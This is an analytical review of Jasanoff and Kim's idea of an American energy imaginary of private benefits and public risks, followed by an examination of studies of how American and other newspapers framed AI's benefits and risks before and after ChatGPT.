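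Jasanoff offered these questions as a complement to prediction. A regulator cannot use them to decide when to stop asking, or how to weigh a town's fears against a region's need for power. Still, Congress took a small step in this direction in 2003, the year she published the article. In the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, it directed the federal nanotechnology programme to seek the public's views through methods such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences, in which lay people question experts and write a report. Officials did not have to follow the advice.

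Nearly two decades later, Jasanoff was still making the same criticism. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), she said that American political culture had ignored problems outside traditional quantification, such as the psychological effects of restarting a plant after an accident. She added that organisers rarely invite scholars from her field, partly because they assign the social sciences to risk management. Under that arrangement, engineers decide how large a risk is before anyone asks what it means to the people who live with it.

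### Coal, corn and the question of who owns a loss

Jasanoff and Kim (2013) pointed out in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and National Energy Policies* that a change of fuel also changes who benefits and who suffers. Replacing coal with uranium or wind alters coastlines, suburbs and working lives. They describe the eight-page article as a think piece, so it is better read as a proposal than as a test of the idea.

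Jasanoff and Kim connect the privatised benefits and nationalised risks of American nuclear power, coal and biofuels with the ideal of the free market, which emphasises opportunity. They use "ownership" in two senses. People may own a problem because they willingly take responsibility for it, or because others hold them responsible when something goes wrong. In their account, American energy policy gave companies ownership of the opportunity and left the public responsible for the loss.

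The laws on the three fuels support this to different degrees. For nuclear power, the evidence is the Price-Anderson Act, although by 1978 a plant's neighbours would have borne far more of a catastrophic loss under that law than the Treasury would.

Black lung, the disease miners get from breathing coal dust, is a clearer example. Since 1978 a federal trust fund has paid benefits to disabled miners when no responsible company is left to pay. A tax on coal finances the fund, but it raised too little, so the fund borrowed from the Treasury. In 2008 Congress wrote off several billion dollars of the debt. "Nationalised" does not describe the losses of people who breathe smoke from power stations, because nobody has underwritten those losses.

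The government's risk in biofuels was mainly commercial. In 2005 Congress required fuel companies to blend rising amounts of biofuel into petrol, and in 2007 it raised the target to 36 billion gallons a year by 2022. Corn growers and distillers gained a guaranteed market. Until the end of 2011 taxpayers also gave blenders 45 cents for each gallon of ethanol, which by then came to roughly $6 billion a year. The promised benefits depended partly on fuel from grass and wood, which companies could barely produce. The 2007 law required 100 million gallons of it in 2010, but the EPA had to cut that to 6.5 million. Range Fuels, which planned to make ethanol from wood in Georgia, received federal grants and a federally guaranteed loan but closed its plant in 2011.

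"Nationalised risk" therefore covers a cap on liability, a fund for sick workers and a subsidised market. In each case someone other than the company bears a possible loss. The phrase is useful for raising the question of who that is, but less useful for answering it, because it could be a neighbour, a taxpayer or a driver buying fuel.

Jasanoff and Kim compare these arrangements with the financial crisis of 2008, when the public took on the losses of a poorly regulated industry that had made huge profits. They quote a description of this as "heads you win, tails we lose", but acknowledge that the bank rescue was much more visible to the public. Congress authorised $700 billion in a few weeks, after the losses had occurred, and voters were furious. Congress had passed the Price-Anderson Act before any commercial reactor accident, and most Americans have never had a reason to read it. The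 comparison suggests that the public overlooks such losses only while they are hypothetical.

### Germany and South Korea

Jasanoff and Kim found that the German state accepted responsibility for nuclear risk more openly. They cite a 1978 Federal Constitutional Court decision about a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it uses, at Kalkar. A lower court had asked whether Germany's 1959 nuclear law was an adequate basis for licensing the reactor. The Constitutional Court ruled that only parliament could make the fundamental choice for or against nuclear power, because the choice affected citizens' freedom and general living conditions. It upheld the law but added that parliament might have to reconsider it if circumstances changed.

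The German ruling was closer to the American rulings of the same year than it first appears. In *Vermont Yankee*, the U.S. Supreme Court also said that the choice belonged to the legislature. The German judges even told citizens they had to bear a residual risk beyond the limits of practical reason. The two countries differed in the standard for risks within those limits. German law required the precautions that current science called for, and officials had to refuse the licence if engineers could not yet provide them.

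The court had declined to stop the reactor, but protests kept the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia from issuing the final permit, and the finished reactor never started up. A Dutch businessman later turned it into an amusement park. In early 2010 the environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, suggested that his government's support for nuclear power lacked the public backing to last. The government still extended the life of Germany's reactors that autumn, but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan the following March.

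Germany also treated liability differently. Since 1985 German law has set no cap on what a reactor owner owes after an accident, although a bankrupt owner can pay only what it has. But the German state has absorbed energy losses too. Jasanoff and Kim mention in a note that it heavily subsidised coal mining through forty years of decline and encouraged miners to retrain. They leave coal out of their German comparison for lack of space, which is unfortunate because coal is one of the three fuels they cover in the American case. In 2017 the state also took over the cost and risk of storing nuclear waste in exchange for about €24 billion from the utilities. Germany therefore nationalised risks as well, but more visibly and with more concern for workers.

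South Korea also differs in that the state directed the opportunities as well as the losses. It opened oil refining to joint ventures with foreign firms in the mid-1960s but kept them under strict control. The military government later became more receptive to American economic demands because it lacked legitimacy at home and needed American endorsement. Many of its policy experts had also trained as economists in the United States. Korean policy was partly a response to American power, so the two countries are not fully independent cases.

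### Where the wording comes from

The phrase "unbounded benefits, limited and manageable risks" is best read as a summary of Jasanoff and Kim's argument, with parts drawn from different places. The nearest source for "unbounded" is the earlier grant proposal, in which Jasanoff and colleagues wrote that Americans imagine technology as constantly and beneficially moving forward while social institutions lag behind, and that American policymakers tend not to assess benefits formally. Benefits that nobody measures have no stated limit, but this is a weaker claim than a promise of unlimited benefits. In 2013 Jasanoff and Kim wrote that future energy supplies promised to be "superabundant", but they were describing the industrial world as a whole.

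"Limited" comes from the proposal's remark about the kinds of harm that officials recognise, and "manageable" sums up the 2009 account of containment. Joining the two words makes it easy to move from the claim that officials consider only physical harm to the separate claim that they think the harm will be small. The Reactor Safety Study considered only physical harm, but it did not assume that the harm would always be small.

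Jasanoff and colleagues also wrote that policymakers in general take credit for a technology's successes but label its bad consequences "unintended", as though nobody had caused them. The same document contains evidence against the pattern. In it, they detected "a mood of sober caution" in how the American and European governments were promoting nanotechnology, which they attributed to the earlier trouble over nuclear power and biotechnology.

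### Whose picture is it?

Some Americans have based their picture of the future on scarcity. In *Morals, Materials, and Technoscience*, Tidwell and Smith (2015) trace the idea of energy security to *Resources for Freedom*, a 1952 report by a presidential commission under William Paley, rather than to the oil shortages of the 1970s, where historians usually place it. The commission worried that the country would run short of raw materials, and it made efficiency a moral matter. It proposed more energy research at home and freer markets in the countries that had the resources. In 1954 a senator told Congress that people should regard the report as an "authoritative text and guide" (quoted in Tidwell and Smith, 2015).

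The Paley report fits only half of the pattern. It did not assume that abundance would arrive by itself, but it expressed confidence that research and trade could deal with the danger. Its remedy also required other countries to change their economic policies. The burden of those changes would fall on people outside the United States, so a scholar who looks only at risks to Americans would overlook those people.

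Smith and Tidwell have objected elsewhere that researchers present the views of experts as those of an entire nation and neglect the experience of ordinary people. Jasanoff and Simmet (2021), in *Renewing the Future*, reply that imaginaries are not tied to nations, and that the 2009 article was meant to examine how "everyday people" come to accept a national vision. The first point is correct for the later definition of imaginaries. The second is less convincing, because the American half of the 2009 article relies heavily on officials and judges. Four Supreme Court opinions show what the government could defend in law, but they are not evidence of what people in Pennsylvania had accepted.

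If imaginaries can exist at any scale, calling this one American also requires separate evidence. Jasanoff and Simmet describe the Pavagada solar park in southern India, which covers 53 square kilometres and can produce about 2 gigawatts. Its promoters presented it as clean and renewable. Local shepherds had no title to the land, so they lost their grazing when the government enclosed it. Former smallholders complained that they had sold their land on bad terms and now had no work. One former farmer, now a guard at the park, was content with a fixed income for 25 years. Here too, in a country with a very different political history, the benefits were prominent and many of the losses fell on people the planners had overlooked.

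The range of American cases is also narrow. Jasanoff and her colleagues chose nuclear power, stem cells and nanotechnology partly because each had become a national issue and was well documented. They did not include technologies that people adopted with little argument, such as the photocopier or the spreadsheet. Hendriks and colleagues found 1,823 publications that cited the main works on imaginaries by the end of 2021, but only about a sixth met their criteria for peer-reviewed articles that made real use of the idea. Energy was the most common subject, nuclear power was the most common kind of energy, and fewer than ten of the studies were historical. The large number of citations is therefore little evidence that the American pattern holds across technologies or over time.

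### Can it be wrong?

A more basic worry is that a determined reader could find an imaginary in any document. In *Capturing the invisible*, Rudek (2021) reviewed 43 articles on energy and concluded that Jasanoff and Kim had not explained how one imaginary becomes dominant while others remain alternatives. He also asked how to measure the effect of performing an imaginary. Without answers, a scholar can argue in a circle, treating a vision's success as both the evidence for its dominance and the result of it.

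Jasanoff and Simmet agree that researchers have misused the idea in this way. They object to treating imaginaries as ready-made causes that explain why a country did or did not change its energy supply. They think scholars should instead use the concept to interpret how a shared vision formed. This avoids the circular reasoning, but it also means that scholars cannot say the American imaginary caused Congress to pass the Price-Anderson Act, only that the Act is part of that imaginary.

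Jasanoff and Kim are less helpful on how to tell when a reading is wrong. When a reviewer asked them to consider the weaknesses of the approach, they answered in a footnote that such concepts cannot easily be called strong or weak, and that a concept either illuminates something or does not. But a reading can seem illuminating and still be mistaken. In their 2013 notes, they observe that South Korea had become relatively careful about the social and environmental effects of biofuels, then decide that this "does not seem to signal a major shift" in the national imaginary. They may be right, but they do not say how much caution would have changed their minds.

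Fieldwork can provide a partial check. The Harvard STS Program recommends open-ended interviews and observation at different kinds of site, including government promotions, protests and consensus conferences. A researcher who hears the same assumption from a minister and from protesters has better evidence than one who finds it in two ministerial speeches. Researchers can also find that a vision has not become an established imaginary. Hendriks and colleagues cite a study by Christiansen and Carton of Swedish plans to remove carbon dioxide from the air, which technical experts and some policymakers backed but the wider society had not taken up.

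### American alarm

Americans have often refused to treat a risk as manageable. In the Delaney Clause of 1958, for example, Congress barred any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Officials could not set a safe level or order a warning instead of a ban, so the clause breaks the pattern when judged by the four checks.

Later events are better evidence for the pattern. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused tumours in rats. Many consumers protested, and Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and told the EPA to allow amounts that carried "a reasonable certainty of no harm". Both times, Congress moved substances from the insupportable category to the manageable one.

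Lawsuits are harder to classify. They arguably fit the pattern, since Americans may tolerate new products because they expect to sue if something goes wrong, which makes the courts one more remedy. But lawsuits have also forced private companies to pay for the harm they did, which is the reverse of nationalised risk. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 in the face of claims from sick workers, and later had to finance a trust to compensate them. So many people applied that in 1995 the trust cut its payments to 10 per cent of the value of each claim, leaving the victims to bear the rest of their losses.

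## 2009 to 2022: benefits and risks in American newspaper stories about AI before ChatGPT

American newspapers published little about AI before 2016. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen 2026) reports that the number of stories in three leading dailies then rose, peaked in 2019 and fell, before surging after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Several groups of researchers have counted how often reporters mentioned benefits and risks before ChatGPT. These counts are the best numerical evidence that American news pictured AI as having unlimited benefits and manageable risks, but they support that claim less than the overall figures suggest. Reporters mentioned benefits only slightly more often than risks, the difference came from business coverage, and almost none of the researchers recorded whether a reporter offered a remedy.

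### A small lead for benefits

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined a sample of 399 articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", published between January 2009 and September 2018 in the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times, USA Today and New York Post. Three graduate students recorded each article's topics, the people it quoted, and any benefits or risks from a fixed list. Fifty-three per cent of the articles mentioned at least one benefit, and 48 per cent mentioned at least one risk.

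The gap between benefits and risks may be smaller than these figures suggest. Chuan and colleagues also sorted every article into one of four groups: benefits only, risks only, both, or neither. Those groups give 195 articles with a benefit (49 per cent), 188 with a risk (47 per cent) and 115 with neither, whereas the text of the paper gives 211 with a benefit and 190 with a risk. The researchers do not explain the difference. On either count, almost as many articles mentioned a risk as a benefit.

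The sample is also less varied than "five newspapers" implies. Chuan and colleagues sampled each paper in proportion to how much it had published, so about two-thirds of the articles came from the New York Times. The New York Post had printed only 14 relevant stories in almost ten years.

The students also rated how specifically each article described a benefit or risk. They rated the descriptions of misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and technical shortcomings as more specific than those of any benefit. Reporters were vaguer about AI escaping control or threatening human existence. The vagueness about benefits partly fits the pattern of unlimited benefits and manageable risks, since a vague promise has no stated limit, though it can still be modest.

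Vicsek and colleagues found a somewhat larger lead for benefits in the last year before ChatGPT. They studied 208 articles that the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three coders judged that benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. The study's main weakness is that it covers only one year and three elite papers.

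For *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (2022), Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen read 1,039 articles about AI and automation published in the New York Times and Washington Post over a much longer period, from 1985 to 2020. They concluded that the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic overall, though mostly gloomy until the end of the 1990s and more hopeful afterwards. They don't report testing whether two readers would classify the same article in the same way. They also describe their "Conflict" frame inconsistently, calling it less prominent in the results section but one of the three most prominent frames in the conclusion.

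Cools and colleagues point out that Fast and Horvitz reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from thirty years of New York Times coverage. But all four studies use the Times, which is the only source for one and the main source for another, so their agreement is weaker evidence about American news than agreement among four separate samples would be. None of the studies covers television or the local press.

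Some larger studies cannot show what is peculiar to the United States because their totals include a British newspaper. *Newspaper coverage of artificial intelligence* (Sun and colleagues, 2020) used 1,776 articles from four newspapers, one of them British. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2024) used software to group 3,098 articles by their vocabulary, and combined the New York Times with the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo.

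Researchers also disagree about the trend. Chuan and colleagues found few negative articles before 2015 and many by 2018, and the share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8 per cent in 2017 to 27 per cent in 2018. *Contending Frames*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes almost the reverse, with threats prominent early and an "Economic Gold Rush" frame peaking later. Both accounts could be right about their own material, because CSET followed four chosen frames, whereas Chuan and colleagues sampled from all articles that mentioned AI.

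### Business stories and company sources

The lead for benefits depends on business coverage. Among the articles that Chuan and colleagues classed mainly as business and economics, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. Among all the others, 45 mentioned only benefits and 74 only risks. Part of that reversal comes from how the articles were sorted, because one of the other topics was "threats". Without that topic, risks still lead by 61 articles to 45.

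The same pattern appears in the 2021–22 sample. Benefits dominated 58 of the Wall Street Journal's 100 articles and costs dominated 27. In the New York Times and Washington Post combined, benefits dominated 37 articles and costs 50. Without the Journal, the country's main business newspaper, American coverage would have appeared to lean towards the costs.

This suggests that the emphasis on benefits comes from how product news reaches reporters, not from a national vision. A company launching a product sends reporters an announcement, offers an executive for interview and arranges a demonstration that works. The reporter has to find an outside critic before the deadline, and that critic may not have seen the product. Stories reported this way will emphasise benefits in any country with technology companies and a business press, whatever its people believe about the future.

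Chuan and colleagues provide some support for this. Of the articles they studied, 65 per cent cited company representatives, 29 per cent cited scientists and 24 per cent cited other experts. Politicians and officials were uncommon as sources until about 2015.

Vicsek and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by asking whether the people quoted had a stake in the particular AI system under discussion. They counted a university researcher describing her own software as an invested party, just like a salesman. The results were striking:

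| Who the article quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the system | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The choice of story could explain both the sources and the tone, so these figures do not prove that one caused the other. A report on a product launch will usually quote the maker and describe what the product is good for, while a reporter investigating a wrongful arrest will look for lawyers and campaigners from the start. The last group also includes articles that quoted nobody, and a columnist may have begun with a complaint. Who gets quoted is still a better guide to these articles than the nationality of the newspaper, since all the newspapers were American.

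Of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI, 38 per cent still focused mainly on its drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticisms. At the Wall Street Journal, the figure was 7 per cent.

Vicsek and colleagues found that extravagant language was rare and that it too usually came from industry, in a sentence or two connected with people developing the system. For example, a Wall Street Journal report on Amazon's plan for its Alexa assistant to imitate the voices of real people, including the dead, contained the claim that we are living in "the golden era of AI". Disappointment was more common. In 2021, for instance, the New York Times looked back at Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* ten years earlier, and treated it as a lesson in technological hubris.

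### How much of this is American?

British coverage also relied heavily on industry. For the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting by six British outlets. These were the Telegraph, the Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired, chosen to cover a range of political views (Wolfson College, *Making Robots Public*, 2019). Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives (Nielsen, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Reuters Institute, 2024). A third of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

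That third can't be compared directly with the American figure of 65 per cent, because the British researchers counted sources, while Chuan and colleagues counted articles with at least one company source. If an article quoted one executive and three professors, only one of its four sources would count as a company source in the British study, but the whole article would count in the American one. The two figures therefore don't show that American reporters relied on companies twice as much.

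In a related analysis, the British team found that stories in London newspapers encouraged readers to expect "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem". That is about as close to the idea of unlimited benefits as anything in the American studies.

Universities may not be independent of industry. The Reuters Institute's follow-up study, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), examined the academics whom reporters in Britain and the United States mention in AI stories. According to the announcement reproduced by ICT in Education, a British website, it covered 300 highly cited experts, ten of whom received 70 per cent of all the news mentions.

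The most one-sided optimism in this literature comes from health news, again from outside the United States. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick, 2020) examined 79 British and 11 Canadian newspaper articles from July 2018 to July 2019, and classed 87 per cent as positive and only four articles as negative. Fifty of the 90 articles described what AI did or would do without qualifiers such as "could" or "possibly". The Daily Mail, for example, ran the headline "Hi-tech computers detect dementia years in advance". Most of the newspapers that covered this result barely mentioned, or left out, the small number of patients in the research.

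Samuel and colleagues call this a picture of optimism, newness and certainty. They also interviewed 18 British and Canadian researchers who used AI to study public health, most of whom regarded it as one more statistical tool, and an uncertain one. The study was a pilot with a small sample, so it cannot establish how British newspapers in general covered the subject, let alone Canadian ones. It does show that some journalists outside the United States wrote about AI as confidently as the American pattern would predict. The tone may also be typical of writing about AI in health. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that discussion of language models in health stayed generally positive from late 2022 to late 2024, while other AI news was becoming more cautious.

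*Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic* does find a difference between American and European newspapers. It reports that American coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic, while European coverage gave a more balanced account of benefits and risks. But the comparison rests on only 35 articles, and the New York Times was the only American newspaper included, so a few enthusiastic stories about vaccine research could have produced the result.

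Other research suggests that this positive tone is common. In a 2025 review of research on AI news, Pablo Sanguinetti found that coverage was mostly positive, speculative and focused on the economy, though criticism was growing. The early American counts are therefore poor evidence of a distinctively American way of picturing AI.

One could still defend the American claim by pointing out that many of the companies quoted in British newspapers were American, so British readers may have been getting an American vision from an American executive. One researcher interviewed by Samuel and colleagues blamed Google for exaggerated reports about AlphaGo, a program that beat a professional at the board game Go. But AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought, so it is hard to say which country's imaginary its publicity belonged to. Researchers would need to record each source's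 nationality and employer, and compare stories about similar products, to settle the matter.

### Limits and remedies

The four checks for the pattern concern limits, remedies and losses, not how often reporters mentioned good and bad effects. So even if only American newspapers mentioned benefits much more often than risks, that would not establish the pattern.

Cools and colleagues used ten frames, arranged on a scale from utopian to dystopian. "Gate to heaven", at the utopian end, presents AI as a cure-all that might free people from work, which fits the claim of unlimited benefits. The more common "Helping hand" frame is also positive, but it doesn't fit that claim because it presents AI as a tool with limited benefits for particular tasks.

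The negative frames divide in the same way. In "Frankenstein's monster", people have already lost control. In "Shortcoming", the machine makes mistakes and a person has to supervise it. Cools and colleagues count both as dystopian, although the second describes a manageable risk and its remedy. They could therefore count an article about a translation program that needs a human editor as pessimistic, even if it fits the American pattern.

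Cools and colleagues noted solutions, causes and moral judgements as they read, but did not publish a count of the solutions. *AI in the headlines*, by Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), is the only one of these early studies with figures for remedies. They searched a news database for English-language articles about the ethics of AI from January 2013 to October 2018 and kept 254. Two of the researchers agreed on categories after coding every tenth article, though they report no score for how often they agreed. The team classed 68 per cent of the articles as balanced or neutral, 22 per cent as critical and 10 per cent as enthusiastic.

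These shares cannot be compared with the 87 per cent in the health study. Ouchchy and colleagues called an article enthusiastic only if it left out the drawbacks, while Samuel and colleagues called one positive even if it mentioned them briefly. Ouchchy and colleagues also sampled articles about ethics rather than health, and an article about ethics is likely to discuss a problem.

Ouchchy and colleagues found a recommendation in 82 per cent of the articles they studied, but the remedies often had little to do with the problems. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that journalists treat risks as fixable. Prejudice was the most common concern, for example when software for screening job applicants learns from a company's biased past decisions. It came up 57 times, but recommendations aimed specifically at bias came up only three times. The mismatch is probably somewhat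 smaller, because some of the 14 calls for transparency may have been meant to expose biased decisions.

The two most common recommendations were to develop ethical guidelines (28 times) and to hold a public debate (27 times). In 2014, for instance, the Financial Times asked whether a driverless car should swerve into pedestrians to save its passengers, and proposed that the public discuss it. Writers who ask for a debate are not claiming to have a sufficient remedy, so the 82 per cent includes many articles that would count against the pattern. Only a closer reading could separate them from articles whose writers thought new guidelines would solve the problem.

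Seven articles mentioned Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules in his science fiction meant to keep robots from harming people. In an interview for NC State's *Talking About How We Talk About the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Coin said that the laws are not a formal ethical framework and are of little use for real systems. They are also an odd choice of reassurance, because many of Asimov's stories are about how the laws go wrong.

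Ouchchy and colleagues also recorded 31 recommendations for regulation, slower deployment or similar controls, and five against regulation. These counts do not show that American reporters in particular wanted more rules, because the sample was not limited to American publications and included at least one item from Business Wire, which distributes companies' press releases.

The table sets out what the published results contain on each of the four checks.

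| Study | Limits on benefits | Limits on risks | Remedies | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | Only how specific the benefits were | Categories for runaway and unforeseeable risks | No data | No data |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Shortcomings of AI in 53% of articles | Runaway or unforeseen risks in 9% | No data | No data |
| Cools and colleagues | Separate frames for a cure-all and a tool | Separate frames for lost control and correctable faults | No published counts | No data |
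| Ouchchy and colleagues | No data | No data | Recommendations in 82%, but not whether the writer thought them enough | Responsibility or liability as an issue in 32 articles |
| Samuel and colleagues | Unhedged claims in 50 of 90 articles | No data | No data | No data |

The best American figures on benefits count against the pattern of picturing them as unlimited. More than half of the articles from 2021–22 mentioned something that AI did badly or could not do. But these were usually limits of current systems, and most of the reporters who compared the present with the future expected improvement. A writer who mentions such limits can still believe that later systems will do almost anything.

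The figures on risk are harder to interpret. Only 9 per cent of those articles raised unforeseen or runaway dangers, and only five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses. Reporters may have thought such dangers were under control or too remote to mention in a story about a new product, so the omissions don't show that reporters saw the risks as limited.

Nobody counted how many articles said who would bear the loss. The 32 articles on responsibility and liability come closest, but a reporter can ask who is responsible for a crash without saying whether the manufacturer, an insurer or the injured pedestrian will pay. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) later examined whom elite American media hold responsible for ethical problems with newer systems. That is useful, although a company that newspapers blame may not be the one that pays.

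## 2022 to 2026: American news about AI after ChatGPT

In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, media attention to AI rose tenfold and writers linked AI more closely with danger, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found that North American newspapers' stories about AI have since carried a warning more often, and celebrated progress less often, than stories from news organisations in China, India and the Middle East.

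This evidence does not easily fit the American pattern, because a country that pictured the benefits of AI as unlimited and its risks as manageable might have optimistic news coverage. The pattern could still hold if the worried stories treat the risks as fixable, but most researchers have measured how worried the stories are without examining whether they do.

### More attention and more alarm

Ryazanov and his colleagues chose free sites such as Fox News, CNN and USA Today because most earlier researchers had relied on the New York Times and other newspapers that charge readers. Eight of their 18 sites were American, five were British and five were Indian. They collected all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI from 5,846 articles, then used software to identify the kind of situation each sentence describes and the part each phrase plays in it. In the headline "Why are artists warning against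 using AI-generated images?", for example, the software labels the situation as a warning, artists as the speakers and AI-generated images as the topic.

This method can detect a warning that a count of positive and negative words would miss, but it is bad at finding remedies. Suppose a reporter wrote, "AI could help criminals to imitate your voice. Your bank can stop them by calling you back." The researchers would have recorded the danger but not the remedy, because only the first sentence mentions AI.

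Ryazanov and colleagues also found that experts and political leaders became more prominent after ChatGPT's launch, which may explain some of the alarm. In the year before the launch, Vicsek and colleagues found that drawbacks dominated 63 per cent of the American articles that quoted a politician or official, but only 30 per cent of those that quoted someone from a company. Politicians tend to appear in the news when there is a problem to discuss, and they often propose a law, so more politicians could mean both more warnings and more remedies.

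Companies kept much of their influence over news about AI. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs the journalism and media ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained in the Columbia Journalism Review that coverage of AI "tends to be led by what the companies say" it will do.

The three leading American dailies were already fairly sober about AI before ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues, who count coverage as hype only if it combines extravagant promises with growing attention, concluded that AI was not in a hype phase between July 2021 and June 2022. They call the mood disillusionment, meaning that expectations had fallen but were still more positive than negative. Of the articles that dealt only with the present, 48 per cent emphasised costs and 39 per cent emphasised benefits, while those that looked ahead were more favourable. Some writers welcomed slow progress because it preserved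 jobs. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* similarly reports that the New York Times and two newspapers in the Netherlands and Brazil were more critical of AI between June 2020 and September 2023 than researchers had assumed, despite their fascination with ChatGPT.

### Cautionary morals in four regions

Piper and Pearman collected articles that 12 news organisations published in English between 1 January 2022 and 9 September 2024. They kept 8,924 articles that were mainly about AI. For comparison they drew another 4,000 from articles that contained the search terms "AI" or "artificial intelligence" but were mainly about something else. (The search for "AI" also caught stories about Air India.)

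They then asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each story in one sentence and reduce it to at most three keywords. They wanted to capture why each story was told, which a list of topics leaves out. For example, a report about a lawyer fined for citing court cases that a chatbot invented would have law as its topic, but its moral might be that professionals must check a machine's work, with "responsibility" and "caution" as the keywords. Human raters found 96 per cent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 per cent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, although the two models often favoured different words.

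The keywords most typical of North America included "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". "Development", "prosperity", "progress" and "collaboration" were more typical of the other regions. Piper and Pearman also drew up a list of 13 cautionary keywords, and found that the share of articles containing at least one of them was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than in the other regions.

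The table shows estimates of how often each region's articles had a cautionary moral, based on the researchers' published regression coefficients. The estimates are for Gemini and the first of the eight prompts the researchers used.

| Region and news organisations | Articles about AI | Cautionary moral, all articles | Where AI is portrayed negatively | Where AI is portrayed positively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
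| North America: Wall Street Journal, New York Times, Washington Post, Globe and Mail | 2,832 | 65% | 77% | 39% |
| Middle East: The National, Gulf News, Al Jazeera English | 1,239 | 54% | 77% | 39% |
| India: Times of India, Hindustan Times, The Hindu | 3,167 | 49% | 72% | 34% |
| China: South China Morning Post, China Daily | 1,686 | 46% | 69% | 30% |

Caution was common everywhere, and even the Chinese figure is close to half. The percentages depend heavily on the model. GPT-4o applied cautionary words much less often than Gemini, and the gap between the two models was about as large as the one between North America and China. Both models labelled every article, so this difference cannot have produced the gap between regions, but it does make 65 per cent an unreliable estimate of the true share of cautionary news.

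### What accounting for sentiment can show

Piper and Pearman had the models label each article as positive, neutral or negative, to test whether North American journalists were especially worried about AI or wrote negatively about most things. They estimated that 33.1 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other regions. For the comparison articles, the estimates were 40.8 per cent in North America and 14.9 to 24.5 per cent elsewhere. North American newspapers were thus more negative than those in other regions about both AI and other subjects, but they were less negative about AI than about other subjects.

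The researchers then repeated their comparison of morals, adjusting for these labels. In effect, they compared a negative story from Washington with a negative story from Delhi, and a positive one with a positive one. The gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0, and stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. American stories still differed from those in India and China, but the difference from the Middle East had practically disappeared, as the table shows.

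In their abstract, Piper and Pearman conclude that general negativity in North American news, rather than greater concern about AI, largely explains the caution. Their evidence does not quite support this, because the label measures how a story treats AI, not how gloomy the story is as a whole. In one version of the prompt, the question was "Is AI positively, negatively, or neutrally represented in this story?" In the other, it was about the story's emotional tone or stance towards AI. A reporter who distrusts AI will probably both portray it negatively and draw a cautionary moral, so controlling for the portrayal removes some of the concern that the researchers were trying to detect.

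The comparison articles are better evidence of general negativity, but the same prompt makes their ratings hard to interpret too. It is hard to say how a story about a delayed Air India flight represents AI, so the model may have rated the delay instead. Separate labels for the story's mood and its portrayal of AI would have been more informative.

Piper and Pearman acknowledge that this kind of analysis cannot establish causes. The adjustment shows that region makes a fairly small difference among stories that portray AI in the same way, but it does not explain why North American journalists portray AI negatively more than twice as often as journalists in the other three regions. Neither 15.1 nor 5.0 therefore measures how much more North Americans worry about AI.

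### How far the caution is American

The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, supplied 15 per cent of the North American articles about AI, so the results are mostly about the United States. The American articles came from the same three elite dailies that Vicsek and colleagues studied. Nearly half were from the Wall Street Journal, whose enthusiasm explained why benefits had led costs before ChatGPT. A lack of business coverage in the sample therefore does not explain the caution.

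The choice of regions to compare with North America matters more. China Daily belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and the government of Qatar funds Al Jazeera. Their journalists may have little freedom to criticise a technology their government promotes, which would make almost any independent newspaper look negative by comparison. Ownership cannot be the whole explanation, because the three Indian newspapers are privately owned and were also much less negative than the North American ones. But the study includes no European newspapers, so it cannot show whether negative coverage is particular to America or common across the West.

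*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares newspaper coverage in Britain, the United States, China and India. Wang and colleagues coded articles with a scheme by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who pair four hopes about intelligent machines with the fears that accompany them. For example, they pair the hope that machines will free people from work with the fear that people will become obsolete. British and American newspapers leaned towards the fears, especially about lost jobs and misinformation, while Chinese and Indian newspapers emphasised technological leadership, economic growth and social progress.

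A third comparison, by Ittefaq and colleagues (2025), covers 12 countries. Piper and Pearman cite it as evidence that North American news is more negative about AI than news from other regions. They also criticise its methods, because software that groups or scores words can miss the point of a story. The comparison is still useful because researchers using different tools reached a similar result.

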